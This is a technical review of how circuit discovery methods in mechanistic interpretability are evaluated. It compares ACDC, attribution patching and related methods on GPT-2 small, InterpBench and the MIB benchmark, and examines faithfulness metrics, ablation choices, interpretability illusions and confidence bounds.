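Gene experiments limit the choice further. Chevalley and colleagues keep only perturbations that change at least 50 genes, appear in at least 25 cells and, where measured, reduce the target gene's activity by at least 30%. These filters remove failed experiments, but they also make the scores mostly describe genes with broad effects. A correct prediction could also look wrong because, as Brouillard and colleagues note, a gene may remain partly active after an attempt to remove it, and CRISPR can affect genes other than its target.

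Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes very large errors from even larger ones. The Wasserstein distance keeps growing with the error, but a variable measured in large units can dominate the average unless the evaluator rescales it.

Finally, a distributional score depends on the fitted parameters as well as the graph. The total variation of 0.68 for the missing strong arrow assumes that the noise in V3 keeps its true variance of 1. A user who fitted the model without V1 would treat V1's influence as noise and estimate a variance of 2. The predicted distribution would be wider and overlap more with the true one, so the total variation would fall to 0.60 even though the same arrow is missing. Peyrard and West fit every graph's parameters in the same way, so that two methods with the same graph get the same score. That makes the comparison between graphs fair, but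 someone who plans to fit the model differently would have to rerun the evaluation.

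## Circuits in language models: overlap with a known circuit against preserved behaviour

Researchers scored the first automated circuit discovery methods against circuits that others had found by hand. They treated each hand-found circuit as the true graph and counted how many of its edges a method recovered.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, does this. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position.

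The published circuit has 26 heads, and most of the work takes three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this on, which makes later heads pay less attention to "Tom".
3. Name mover heads copy the name that still has their attention, "Anna", to the output.

The circuit also has negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name, and backup name movers, which take over if someone ablates the name movers. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the model's margin for the correct name fell by only 5%.

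To test the whole circuit, they replaced the signals of all other heads with averages. The circuit kept 87% of the intact model's margin.

### Scoring ACDC by recovered edges

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this circuit and others to test a method called ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output:

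1. Pick a component and one of the edges that lead into it.
2. Replace the signal on that edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, such as one with other names.
3. Measure how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's predictions and those of the remaining circuit.
4. If the increase is below a threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
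5. Continue until every remaining edge has had its turn.

A lower threshold leaves a larger circuit. Conmy and colleagues calculated recall and the false positive rate at many thresholds. The false positive rate is the share of edges outside the hand-found circuit that the method included. Plotting recall against the false positive rate gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random guessing.

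"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with two older methods adapted from work on shrinking networks. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, and head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based estimate. Each method can be set to preserve either the model's full predictions, measured by KL divergence, or just its margin on the task.

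| Task | What the method preserves | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Full predictions | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Task margin | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | Full predictions | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Task margin | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | Full predictions | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Task margin | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

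In the Greater-Than task, the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In the docstring task, a small model names the next variable in a Python function's documentation.

ACDC recovers edges best on all three tasks when the methods preserve full predictions. On IOI, the order of the methods reverses when they preserve the task margin instead. This is partly because a circuit that leaves out the negative heads can have a larger margin than the full model, so maximizing the margin doesn't help a method find them.

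A method with a high AUC can also return many false edges, because true edges are rare. Conmy and colleagues represent the IOI circuit as 1,041 edges out of 32,923. A method that found all of them with a false positive rate of only 5% would also return about 1,600 false edges, for a precision of about 40%.

Recall and circuit faithfulness are useful measures only if circuit size is controlled. The whole network gets a perfect score on both because it contains every true edge and reproduces its own behaviour exactly, although its precision on IOI would be about 3%. Similarly, a full graph in the right causal order gets a perfect structural intervention distance. Researchers therefore compare circuits of equal size, plot behaviour against the number of edges, or subtract a penalty for each edge.

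### Edge attribution patching

ACDC runs the network again for each edge it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the importance of every edge from two forward runs and one backward pass:

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and record the output z′ᵤ of each component u.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the outputs zᵤ.
3. Choose a loss L, such as the task margin with its sign flipped. Work backwards through the clean run to find ∇ᵥL, the rate at which the loss changes with the input of each component v.
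4. Score each edge with the formula

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

The score estimates how much the loss would rise if only this edge carried its corrupted signal, assuming the loss changes at a constant rate between the clean signal and the corrupted one.

That assumption fails when a signal is already so strong that small changes to it don't affect the loss. In an invented example, the loss is −z when a signal z is between 0 and 1, and −1 when z is higher. The signal is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so corrupting it raises the loss from −1 to 0. But the loss is flat at z = 3, so its gradient there is zero and EAP gives the edge carrying the signal a score of zero.

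Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words to the network. If e is the clean embedding, e′ the corrupted one and m the number of steps, then

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)),

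where the sum runs over k = 1 to m. In the example, if the signal moves in step with the blend, five steps give values of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at the first and 0 at the rest, which averages to −0.2. Multiplying by −3, the change in the signal, gives a score of 0.6. That is still below the true effect of 1, but enough to keep the edge from looking useless. More steps would bring the score closer to 1.

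Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP. They then build the circuit backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. Using absolute scores allows the circuit to include negative components too.

### High overlap with low faithfulness

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored EAP by overlap and reported that the edges EAP ranked highest recovered the components of hand-found circuits with high precision and recall. Hanna and colleagues tested whether such circuits also preserve the model's behaviour, comparing EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness as the share of the gap between corrupted and clean performance that the circuit recovered.

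| Task | Example | Circuit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John gave a bottle of milk to" → Mary | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6; exact patching soon exceeds 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → she | Both pass 0.8 but trail exact patching in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "from the year 1741 to the year 17" → 42 or later | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
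| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" → Albania | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → are | EAP recovers nothing until the circuit has 1,000 edges |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" → gems | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP about half |

Overlap and faithfulness conflicted most clearly for the hand-found circuits. The smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

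These overlap figures count components, so a method could find the right heads and still connect them wrongly. The published IOI circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although Wang and colleagues found that the model could not do the task without those after the first layer. A method can therefore match the published heads and still miss connections that the task needs.

On subject–verb agreement, an EAP circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but preserved the behaviour much less well. Hanna and colleagues think a single missing edge, from the input to the first MLP, is the likely cause. An overlap score, like the structural Hamming distance, counts this as one error among hundreds. They suggest weighting edges by importance, which would require authors to publish a score for every edge in their circuits.

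They also ran each task's circuit on other tasks. The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that are in at least one of them. Across nine tasks, overlap had a correlation of 0.86 with how well one circuit worked on the other's task. Most of that correlation comes from nearly identical circuits, which work on each other's tasks, and nearly separate ones, which don't. The circuits for capitals and categories had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it on other tasks.

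### Why a hand-found circuit is a doubtful truth

Low overlap might also mean that the hand-found circuit is wrong. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. On the docstring task, ACDC left out two heads from the published circuit that turned out to be irrelevant to the test prompts. It also found a head that the original researchers had added later to improve performance. Scoring ACDC against the original list of heads would have counted all three as errors.

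Wang and colleagues found that their own circuit was incomplete. Ablating the same heads in a complete circuit and in the full model should have similar effects. For some sets of heads, however, the resulting margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's margin.

The list of true edges also differs between papers. Wang and colleagues describe groups of heads and the information that passes between them. Conmy and colleagues turned this into edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next, while Geng and colleagues count 963 edges. The circuit's score varies too. It keeps 87% of the margin in Wang and colleagues' test and 79% in Conmy and colleagues' version, but Geng and colleagues found that it gives the same answer as the model on 99% of new prompts.

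Published descriptions of individual heads can be inaccurate too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a Pythia-160M head that an earlier study had called a previous-token head. Across 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent that explains what each part of a circuit does, and compared its answers with published ones. The language model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the IOI circuit's heads and their roles from memory. Agreement with a famous circuit may therefore partly reflect recall. The agent also relied on its experimental results, since it did much worse when the researchers replaced most of them with scrambled ones.

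### What only a true circuit can reveal

A true circuit is still needed despite these problems. Wang and colleagues describe a network with two separate circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. A recovered circuit that contains only one of them has perfect faithfulness. If the two are the same size, its recall is 50%, which shows that half the mechanism is missing. Ablating the recovered half would not switch the behaviour off, much as ablating the name movers barely affects IOI.

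Testing one edge at a time works badly on a network with two redundant routes. In the intact network, corrupting either route alone changes nothing, so exact patching scores both as unimportant. ACDC would remove the first route it tested, since the second still works, and then keep the second.

Knowing the mechanism can also help predict behaviour on new kinds of input. The IOI circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name too. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence instead mentioned the name that was already repeated, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

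### Models with built-in circuits

Researchers can get a reliable true circuit by building the network around it. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2. The program might reverse a list or calculate the fraction of letters so far that are x. The compiler places each step in a particular component, so researchers know which connections matter.

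Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on these two programs. It recovered both circuits perfectly when they replaced removed signals with zeros. When they used values from another input instead, the AUC was 0.679 for the x program and 0.2 for list reversal. The score therefore depends on the type of ablation even when the correct circuit is known for certain. Compiled networks also differ from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero.

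Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made the networks more realistic by training them to follow a known circuit. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one a simplified IOI circuit. The training has three goals:

- The network gives the right answer.
- Swapping the signal of a circuit component between two inputs changes the output as the intended program predicts.
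- Swapping the signal of any other component leaves the output unchanged.

The third goal is the main innovation. Without it, components outside the intended circuit can perform part of the computation, which makes the supposed ground truth wrong.

Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main networks until it met both swapping goals on every test in a validation set. They also checked the circuits by ablation. When they replaced components' outputs with averages, only components in the circuit mattered. When they used zeros instead, some components outside the circuit mattered too, which may mean that the circuits aren't entirely correct or that zero ablation is unreliable.

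On these 16 networks, ACDC had the highest AUC overall, but the difference from EAP-IG wasn't statistically significant. The version of subnetwork probing that selects edges scored slightly lower, while the version that selects components did significantly worse than ACDC. Plain EAP also did poorly. Earlier tests against circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

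EAP's poor result may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found very small gradients in these networks, possibly because training had reached perfect scores, and EAP depends on the gradient at a single point. InterpBench networks are also tiny and each do only one task, so a method that does well on them may still fail on a large language model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

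*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compares circuits mainly by how well they preserve the model's behaviour. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus an InterpBench-style network with a known IOI circuit.

To avoid favouring one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues ask each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They plot circuit faithfulness f against the share of edges k and calculate two areas:

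- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is ∫ f dk, the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is ∫ |1 − f| dk, the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness. Lower is better.

If one method's circuits recover 80% of the model's margin at every size up to half the network and 100% above that, its CPR is 0.9 and its CMD is 0.1. If another method's circuits recover 120% up to half the network and 100% above that, perhaps because they leave out negative components, its CPR is 1.1 and its CMD is also 0.1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well and CMD for explaining its whole algorithm.

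CMD is meant to reward finding negative components as well, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that it can penalize this instead. A method that identifies a strong negative component adds it early, which lowers faithfulness in the smaller circuits and worsens the CMD.

Both areas also give little weight to small circuits, because sizes up to 2% of the network take up only 2% of the horizontal axis. Hanna and colleagues consider that range the most useful. A method whose circuits failed completely at every tested size up to 1% and worked perfectly from 2% would have a CMD of about 0.015.

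The table compares behaviour on GPT-2 small with edge recovery on the network whose IOI circuit is known. Counterfactual ablation means resampling from a fixed partner prompt.

| Method | Ablation used in the search | CMD on GPT-2 small, IOI | Edge-recovery AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | Counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP | Mean | 0.29 | 0.78 |
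| EAP | Learned values | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learned edge mask | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching on components | Counterfactual | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| The same with integrated gradients | Counterfactual | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | None | 0.42 | 0.71 |
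| Random scores | None | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact edge patching has the best CMD but the worst edge recovery, below even random scores. The ten methods other than random scores form 45 pairs. CMD and edge recovery order 19 of these pairs the same way and 19 the opposite way, and the other 7 are tied on one measure.

The two columns come from different networks, which weakens this as evidence of a conflict. Exact patching also did badly on IOI in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.49, so its success on GPT-2 small doesn't necessarily carry over to other models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is slow. The evaluation uses counterfactual ablation, which favours methods that also use it to find circuits. That may explain why EAP with mean ablation has a much worse CMD than EAP with counterfactual ablation but slightly better edge recovery.

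Averaged over all models and tasks, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on both CPR and CMD. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the attribution patching approximation.

### Combining recovery, necessity and specificity

Circuit faithfulness can misorder even circuits of equal size, so some researchers now add other checks. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small. The agent earns a reward for each edge it removes and a large penalty if circuit faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka then applied three checks to the resulting circuits:

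- Recovery: the circuit contains the heads that earlier studies identified.
- Necessity: ablating the circuit in the full model destroys the behaviour.
- Specificity: a random circuit of the same size does not preserve the behaviour.

A circuit that contains only one of two parallel routes would fail the necessity test. The specificity test guards against circuits that do well only because they are large.

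Khadka tested the agent on seven behaviours not seen in training. For the six with published circuits, the agent recovered 42 of 44 known heads. In all seven cases, ablating the recovered circuit removed almost all of the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size preserved none of it.

The recovery check is easier to pass than one based on edge count, because it ignores how the heads connect and does not penalize extra heads. The multiple-choice circuit contains all three known heads, but it has 819 edges in a model with 144 heads. The agent's first circuit for a simple logic task passed all three checks with 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.83. After brief further training, the agent found a circuit for the same task with 290 edges and a faithfulness of 0.92.

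## When circuit faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use circuit faithfulness both to search for circuits and to judge the ones they find. In both cases, they assume that, of two circuits of the same size, the one with the higher score reproduces the model better. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption by checking which of the two circuits more often gives the same answers as the model on new prompts.

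### Two scores for the same circuit

Faithfulness, F, is again the negative KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the circuit's, averaged over a set of validation prompts. Q is again the share of the circuit's answers on separate test prompts that match the intact model's. For Greater-Than, any year later than the starting year counts as correct.

F can use resampling, mean or zero ablation, but Q always uses resampling. Switching the ablation method therefore changes how F ranks the circuits but not how Q ranks them. Each task has 100 validation prompts and 100 test prompts. Under resampling, each prompt runs with the same three donors for every circuit.

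The study covers fourteen tasks. IOI, Greater-Than and acronym completion use GPT-2 small, and the docstring task uses a four-layer language model. The other ten come from InterpBench, whose small networks have built-in circuits. The known circuits range from 8 attention heads for acronyms to 963 edges for IOI.

### Random edits to known circuits

Geng and colleagues first tested the score without using any discovery method. They replaced randomly chosen components of each known circuit with the same number from outside it. The replacements ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level. Average Q fell further as more of the circuit was replaced. On IOI, it fell from 99.0% for the original circuit to 94.7% with 5% of the edges replaced and 47.7% with 75% replaced.

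The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that faithfulness misranked. The number in brackets is the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the worse circuit in those pairs.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
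| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 0.7% to 16.3% | 1.1% to 21.6% | 8.4% to 70.2% |

On the Greater-Than task, switching from resampling to zero ablation raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4% for the same circuits. Replacing half of the original circuit's edges lowered average accuracy from 99.7% to 55.7%, yet zero ablation misranked 26 of the 30 comparisons between the original and these damaged versions.

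Under resampling, most misrankings caused only a small loss. Across the four language-model tasks, the median loss was 1 point, and 333 of the 2,879 misrankings caused a loss of at least 5 points. Under zero ablation, the median loss was 14.1 points.

### Circuits from discovery methods

Random edits can produce circuits that nobody would propose. Geng and colleagues therefore also ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level subnetwork probing. They ran each method 30 times per task, which gave 1,680 circuits, all the same size as the known circuit for their task. They then compared circuits found by the same method. These are the results for the four language-model tasks, again with the average loss in brackets:

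| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Excluding the pairs that tie in Q, about 15% of the total, raises the overall misranking rate to 21% under resampling, 33% under mean ablation and 49% under zero ablation. Under zero ablation, choosing the more faithful of two discovered circuits was therefore about as reliable as choosing at random.

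The misranking rates are higher than for random edits, probably because circuits from the same method are often close in quality. The losses are correspondingly small. Under resampling, the median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 of 959 misrankings lost 5 points or more. On the InterpBench tasks, the median was 0.11 points. Changing the formula for faithfulness made little difference on the language-model tasks. KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all pairs under resampling, compared with 16.4% for the margin in raw scores and 17.6% for the margin in probabilities.

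### Is the "better" circuit really better?

Some of these misrankings may be due to chance. When a task has one answer per prompt, 100 prompts with three donors each give 300 answers, so a loss of 0.67 points is two answers. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for counting a misranking. If two circuits differ by 0.67 points and, on 2% of prompts, exactly one of them matches the model, it would take about 1,700 prompts, with one donor each, for a 95% confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero. With 100 prompts, another sample could easily reverse the order.

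KL divergence and answer agreement can also rank circuits differently. Suppose the intact model gives two possible answers probabilities of 51% and 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, while another gives them 95% and 5%. The first circuit has a KL divergence of 0.0008 but chooses the other answer. The second has a divergence of 0.80 but agrees with the model. Q therefore ranks the overconfident circuit higher, while faithfulness ranks the first circuit higher because it is closer to the model's uncertainty. Someone who wants to explain that uncertainty would have good reason to prefer the faithfulness ranking.

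A further problem is that Q measures how a circuit behaves when resampling replaces the signals outside it, not how it behaves inside the intact model. So when zero ablation misranks a pair, the two ablation methods rank the circuits differently, and the comparison alone can't show that the resampling ranking is right. This objection doesn't apply to misrankings under resampling, where F and Q use the same kind of ablation, but those misrankings also have the smallest losses.

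A high Q does not mean that a circuit has the right structure. On the ten InterpBench tasks, the EAP-IG circuits had an average Q of 99.7% to 100%. They beat the built-in circuit on nine tasks and tied on the tenth. Because the built-in circuit is the true graph, an edge count would rank it first every time.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the built-in circuits. To run them in the same software as the others, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of every component in each circuit, which expanded the largest circuit from 30 listed edges to 587. A discovery method could choose any 587 edges, so it could replace unimportant connections with more helpful ones. Hand-found circuits can also do worse than discovered ones. The published docstring circuit had a Q of 34.0%, while the circuits from edge-level subnetwork probing averaged 37.2%.

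### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute many misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components depend on signals from outside the circuit, so when an evaluator replaces those signals, the components may stop working as they do in the intact model.

For example, suppose a component in the circuit computes max(0, s + b − 1). The signal s comes from inside the circuit and is 0 or 1, depending on the prompt. The signal b comes from outside the circuit and is always 1, so in the intact model the component outputs s. If an evaluator sets b to zero, the component outputs 0 on every prompt and seems useless. A cruder component that doesn't need b would keep working, and its circuit could score higher. Mean ablation and resampling would leave b at 1, so neither would cause this problem. But if b varied between prompts, resampling could supply the wrong value from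 a donor prompt.

If the replaced signals cause a misranking, restoring some of the original ones should correct it. Geng and colleagues tried this on 100 pairs of circuits from the discovery experiment. They chose pairs that faithfulness misranked on both the validation and the test prompts, with a difference in Q of at least 0.5 points. The average difference was 3.36 points. For each pair, the search went as follows:

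1. Record the signals that the intact model produces on each prompt.
2. Group the connections outside the circuits by the component that receives them.
3. Pick 80% of the groups at random and restore their original signals. Check whether the better circuit now has the higher faithfulness on the validation prompts. Do this for ten random picks.
4. Repeat the process with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups. Each time, draw from the first pick that worked at the previous level, or from all the groups if none did.
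5. Test every successful pick on the test prompts.

The search corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. Restoring 80% of the groups worked in 92 cases, and restoring 5% worked in 60. At 5%, a typical successful pick restored the signals to one component, over 17 connections.

However, the search had up to 50 chances per case. If each pick had an independent 10% chance of reversing the ranking, at least one of 50 picks would succeed 99.5% of the time. The picks were not independent, and most of the successes carried over to new prompts, so pure chance is an unlikely explanation. Still, the study has no control group, such as the same search run on correctly ranked pairs, to show how often restoring signals makes a correct ranking wrong. If that happened just as often, it would suggest that restoring signals changes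 rankings rather than correcting them.

Restoring 80% of the groups also gives both circuits many of the intact model's signals, including information they may be unable to compute themselves. The corrections at the 5% level are better evidence that replaced signals contributed to these misrankings, because most of the ablation remains in place. But the 96% figure applies only to selected cases, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all misrankings context distortion causes.

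### The ablation method helps define the task

Researchers had already found that a circuit's score depends heavily on how they ablate the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices an evaluator must make, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, which replacement values to use, and whether to ablate at every position in the text. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination.

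They then varied these choices for the published IOI circuit, which originally kept 87% of the model's margin. Depending on the method, the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating edges at the positions specified by the circuit most closely matches the original hypothesis, but it gave a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does.

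The faithfulness score also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose the model's margin is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 288%, because the circuit scores 500% on the second prompt. The original study averaged the margins first, which hides how much the score varies between prompts.

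Miller and colleagues also explain why ACDC had done badly under resampling on a network compiled to calculate the fraction of letters so far that are x. One edge in this network carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every input of the same length, so resampling replaces the signal with an identical one and the network still works, while zero ablation removes the signal and breaks the network. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as a true edge while using resampling to search. When Miller and colleagues counted only the edges needed under resampling as true, and adapted the older methods to select edges, ACDC and both older methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

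The choice of ablation therefore affects what the circuit has to compute. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit has to determine that the next word is a name and then select the right one. Under mean ablation, the mean activations supply the general context, so the circuit only has to select between the names. This may also explain the Greater-Than result. A circuit may be good at selecting a later year but rely on signals from outside the circuit to determine that a two-digit number comes next. Zero ablation would give it a low score because it removes those signals, which resampling preserves.

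### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce the expected output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when researchers patch only part of a component's activation. An activation is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers can change it along a single direction v. If v has length 1, copying from prompt A into prompt B gives

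patched activation = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead, using a network with one input x and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

The first unit is disconnected, since it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Copying the third unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5.

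But copying along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units, works just as well. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The variation in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the signal runs through the first two units.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. In the IOI task, the model tracks which of the two names comes first, and earlier work had found no significant role in this for the layer 8 MLP. They trained a direction in that MLP so that copying the activation along it between prompts with the names in opposite orders would change the model's answer. The table gives the average reduction in the model's margin for the correct name, where 100% would remove the margin entirely.

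| Part of the MLP's activation copied | Reduction in margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Makelov and colleagues found that copying the whole activation slightly increased the margin, while copying one direction removed almost half of it. Most of that effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. They conclude that the patch activated a dormant pathway. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream, which carries information between layers. Removing the disconnected part of that direction reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

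Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the method used to train these directions, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that changing 4.2% of answers shows a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this second point, noting that several components often share a job. Intervening on one component can therefore matter if it removes half of the margin, even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

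Wu and colleagues also object that removing the disconnected part can lead us to reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, they apply this test to the third unit, which carries the signal. The removal leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original effect remains.

However, this calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same direction. The example therefore shows that the test can miss bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

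Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general check, comparing the effect of copying a part with that of copying the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the table above, the trained direction removes 46.7% of the margin and the whole activation adds 8%, so by this approximation the rest of the activation must add about 55%. Makelov and colleagues had considered whether two parts of the MLP both carry the name order and cancel out. They thought this unlikely because their results suggest that the same would then be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

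Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. The usual objective rewards a larger effect even when it exceeds that of the whole state. On a film-review task, a trained direction in the final internal state of a small Qwen model had three times the effect of copying the entire state. Across fourteen models, results came close to the true effect when the direction was trained to match it. A larger effect therefore isn't evidence that a direction is a better account of the model.

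### Confidence bounds that allow for searching

Some errors in ranking circuits come from testing too few prompts, or from stopping when the result looks good. Asiaee proposes certified interventional fidelity to address these errors. The evaluator first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses how to score each test from 0 to 1. The target, θ, is the average score over all those inputs and interventions.

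An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the interval after every test and stops at a favourable moment will be wrong more often than the stated error rate. A confidence sequence avoids this because, with probability at least 1 − δ, it contains θ after every test, however long the evaluation continues. A simple version puts the limits at

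average score ± √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

and n is the number of tests so far. The values of δₙ add up to δ, which limits the total risk of error over all the checks. With δ = 5% and 1,000 tests, the limits are 9.5 points either side of the average, compared with 4.3 points for a similar interval with a fixed number of tests.

Asiaee also uses a version based on betting, which gives narrower limits. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that m is wrong. If m is right, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ units is at most δ. The evaluator can therefore rule out any m for which the money reaches that amount, which is 20 units when δ is 5%. The limits tighten quickly when the scores vary little. In tests of IOI circuits with 3 to 13 heads, 2,000 runs gave limits of about ±0.5 points with betting and ±7 points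 with the simple version. The circuits' average scores ranged only from 95.9% to 97.2%, so the simple limits could not separate them.

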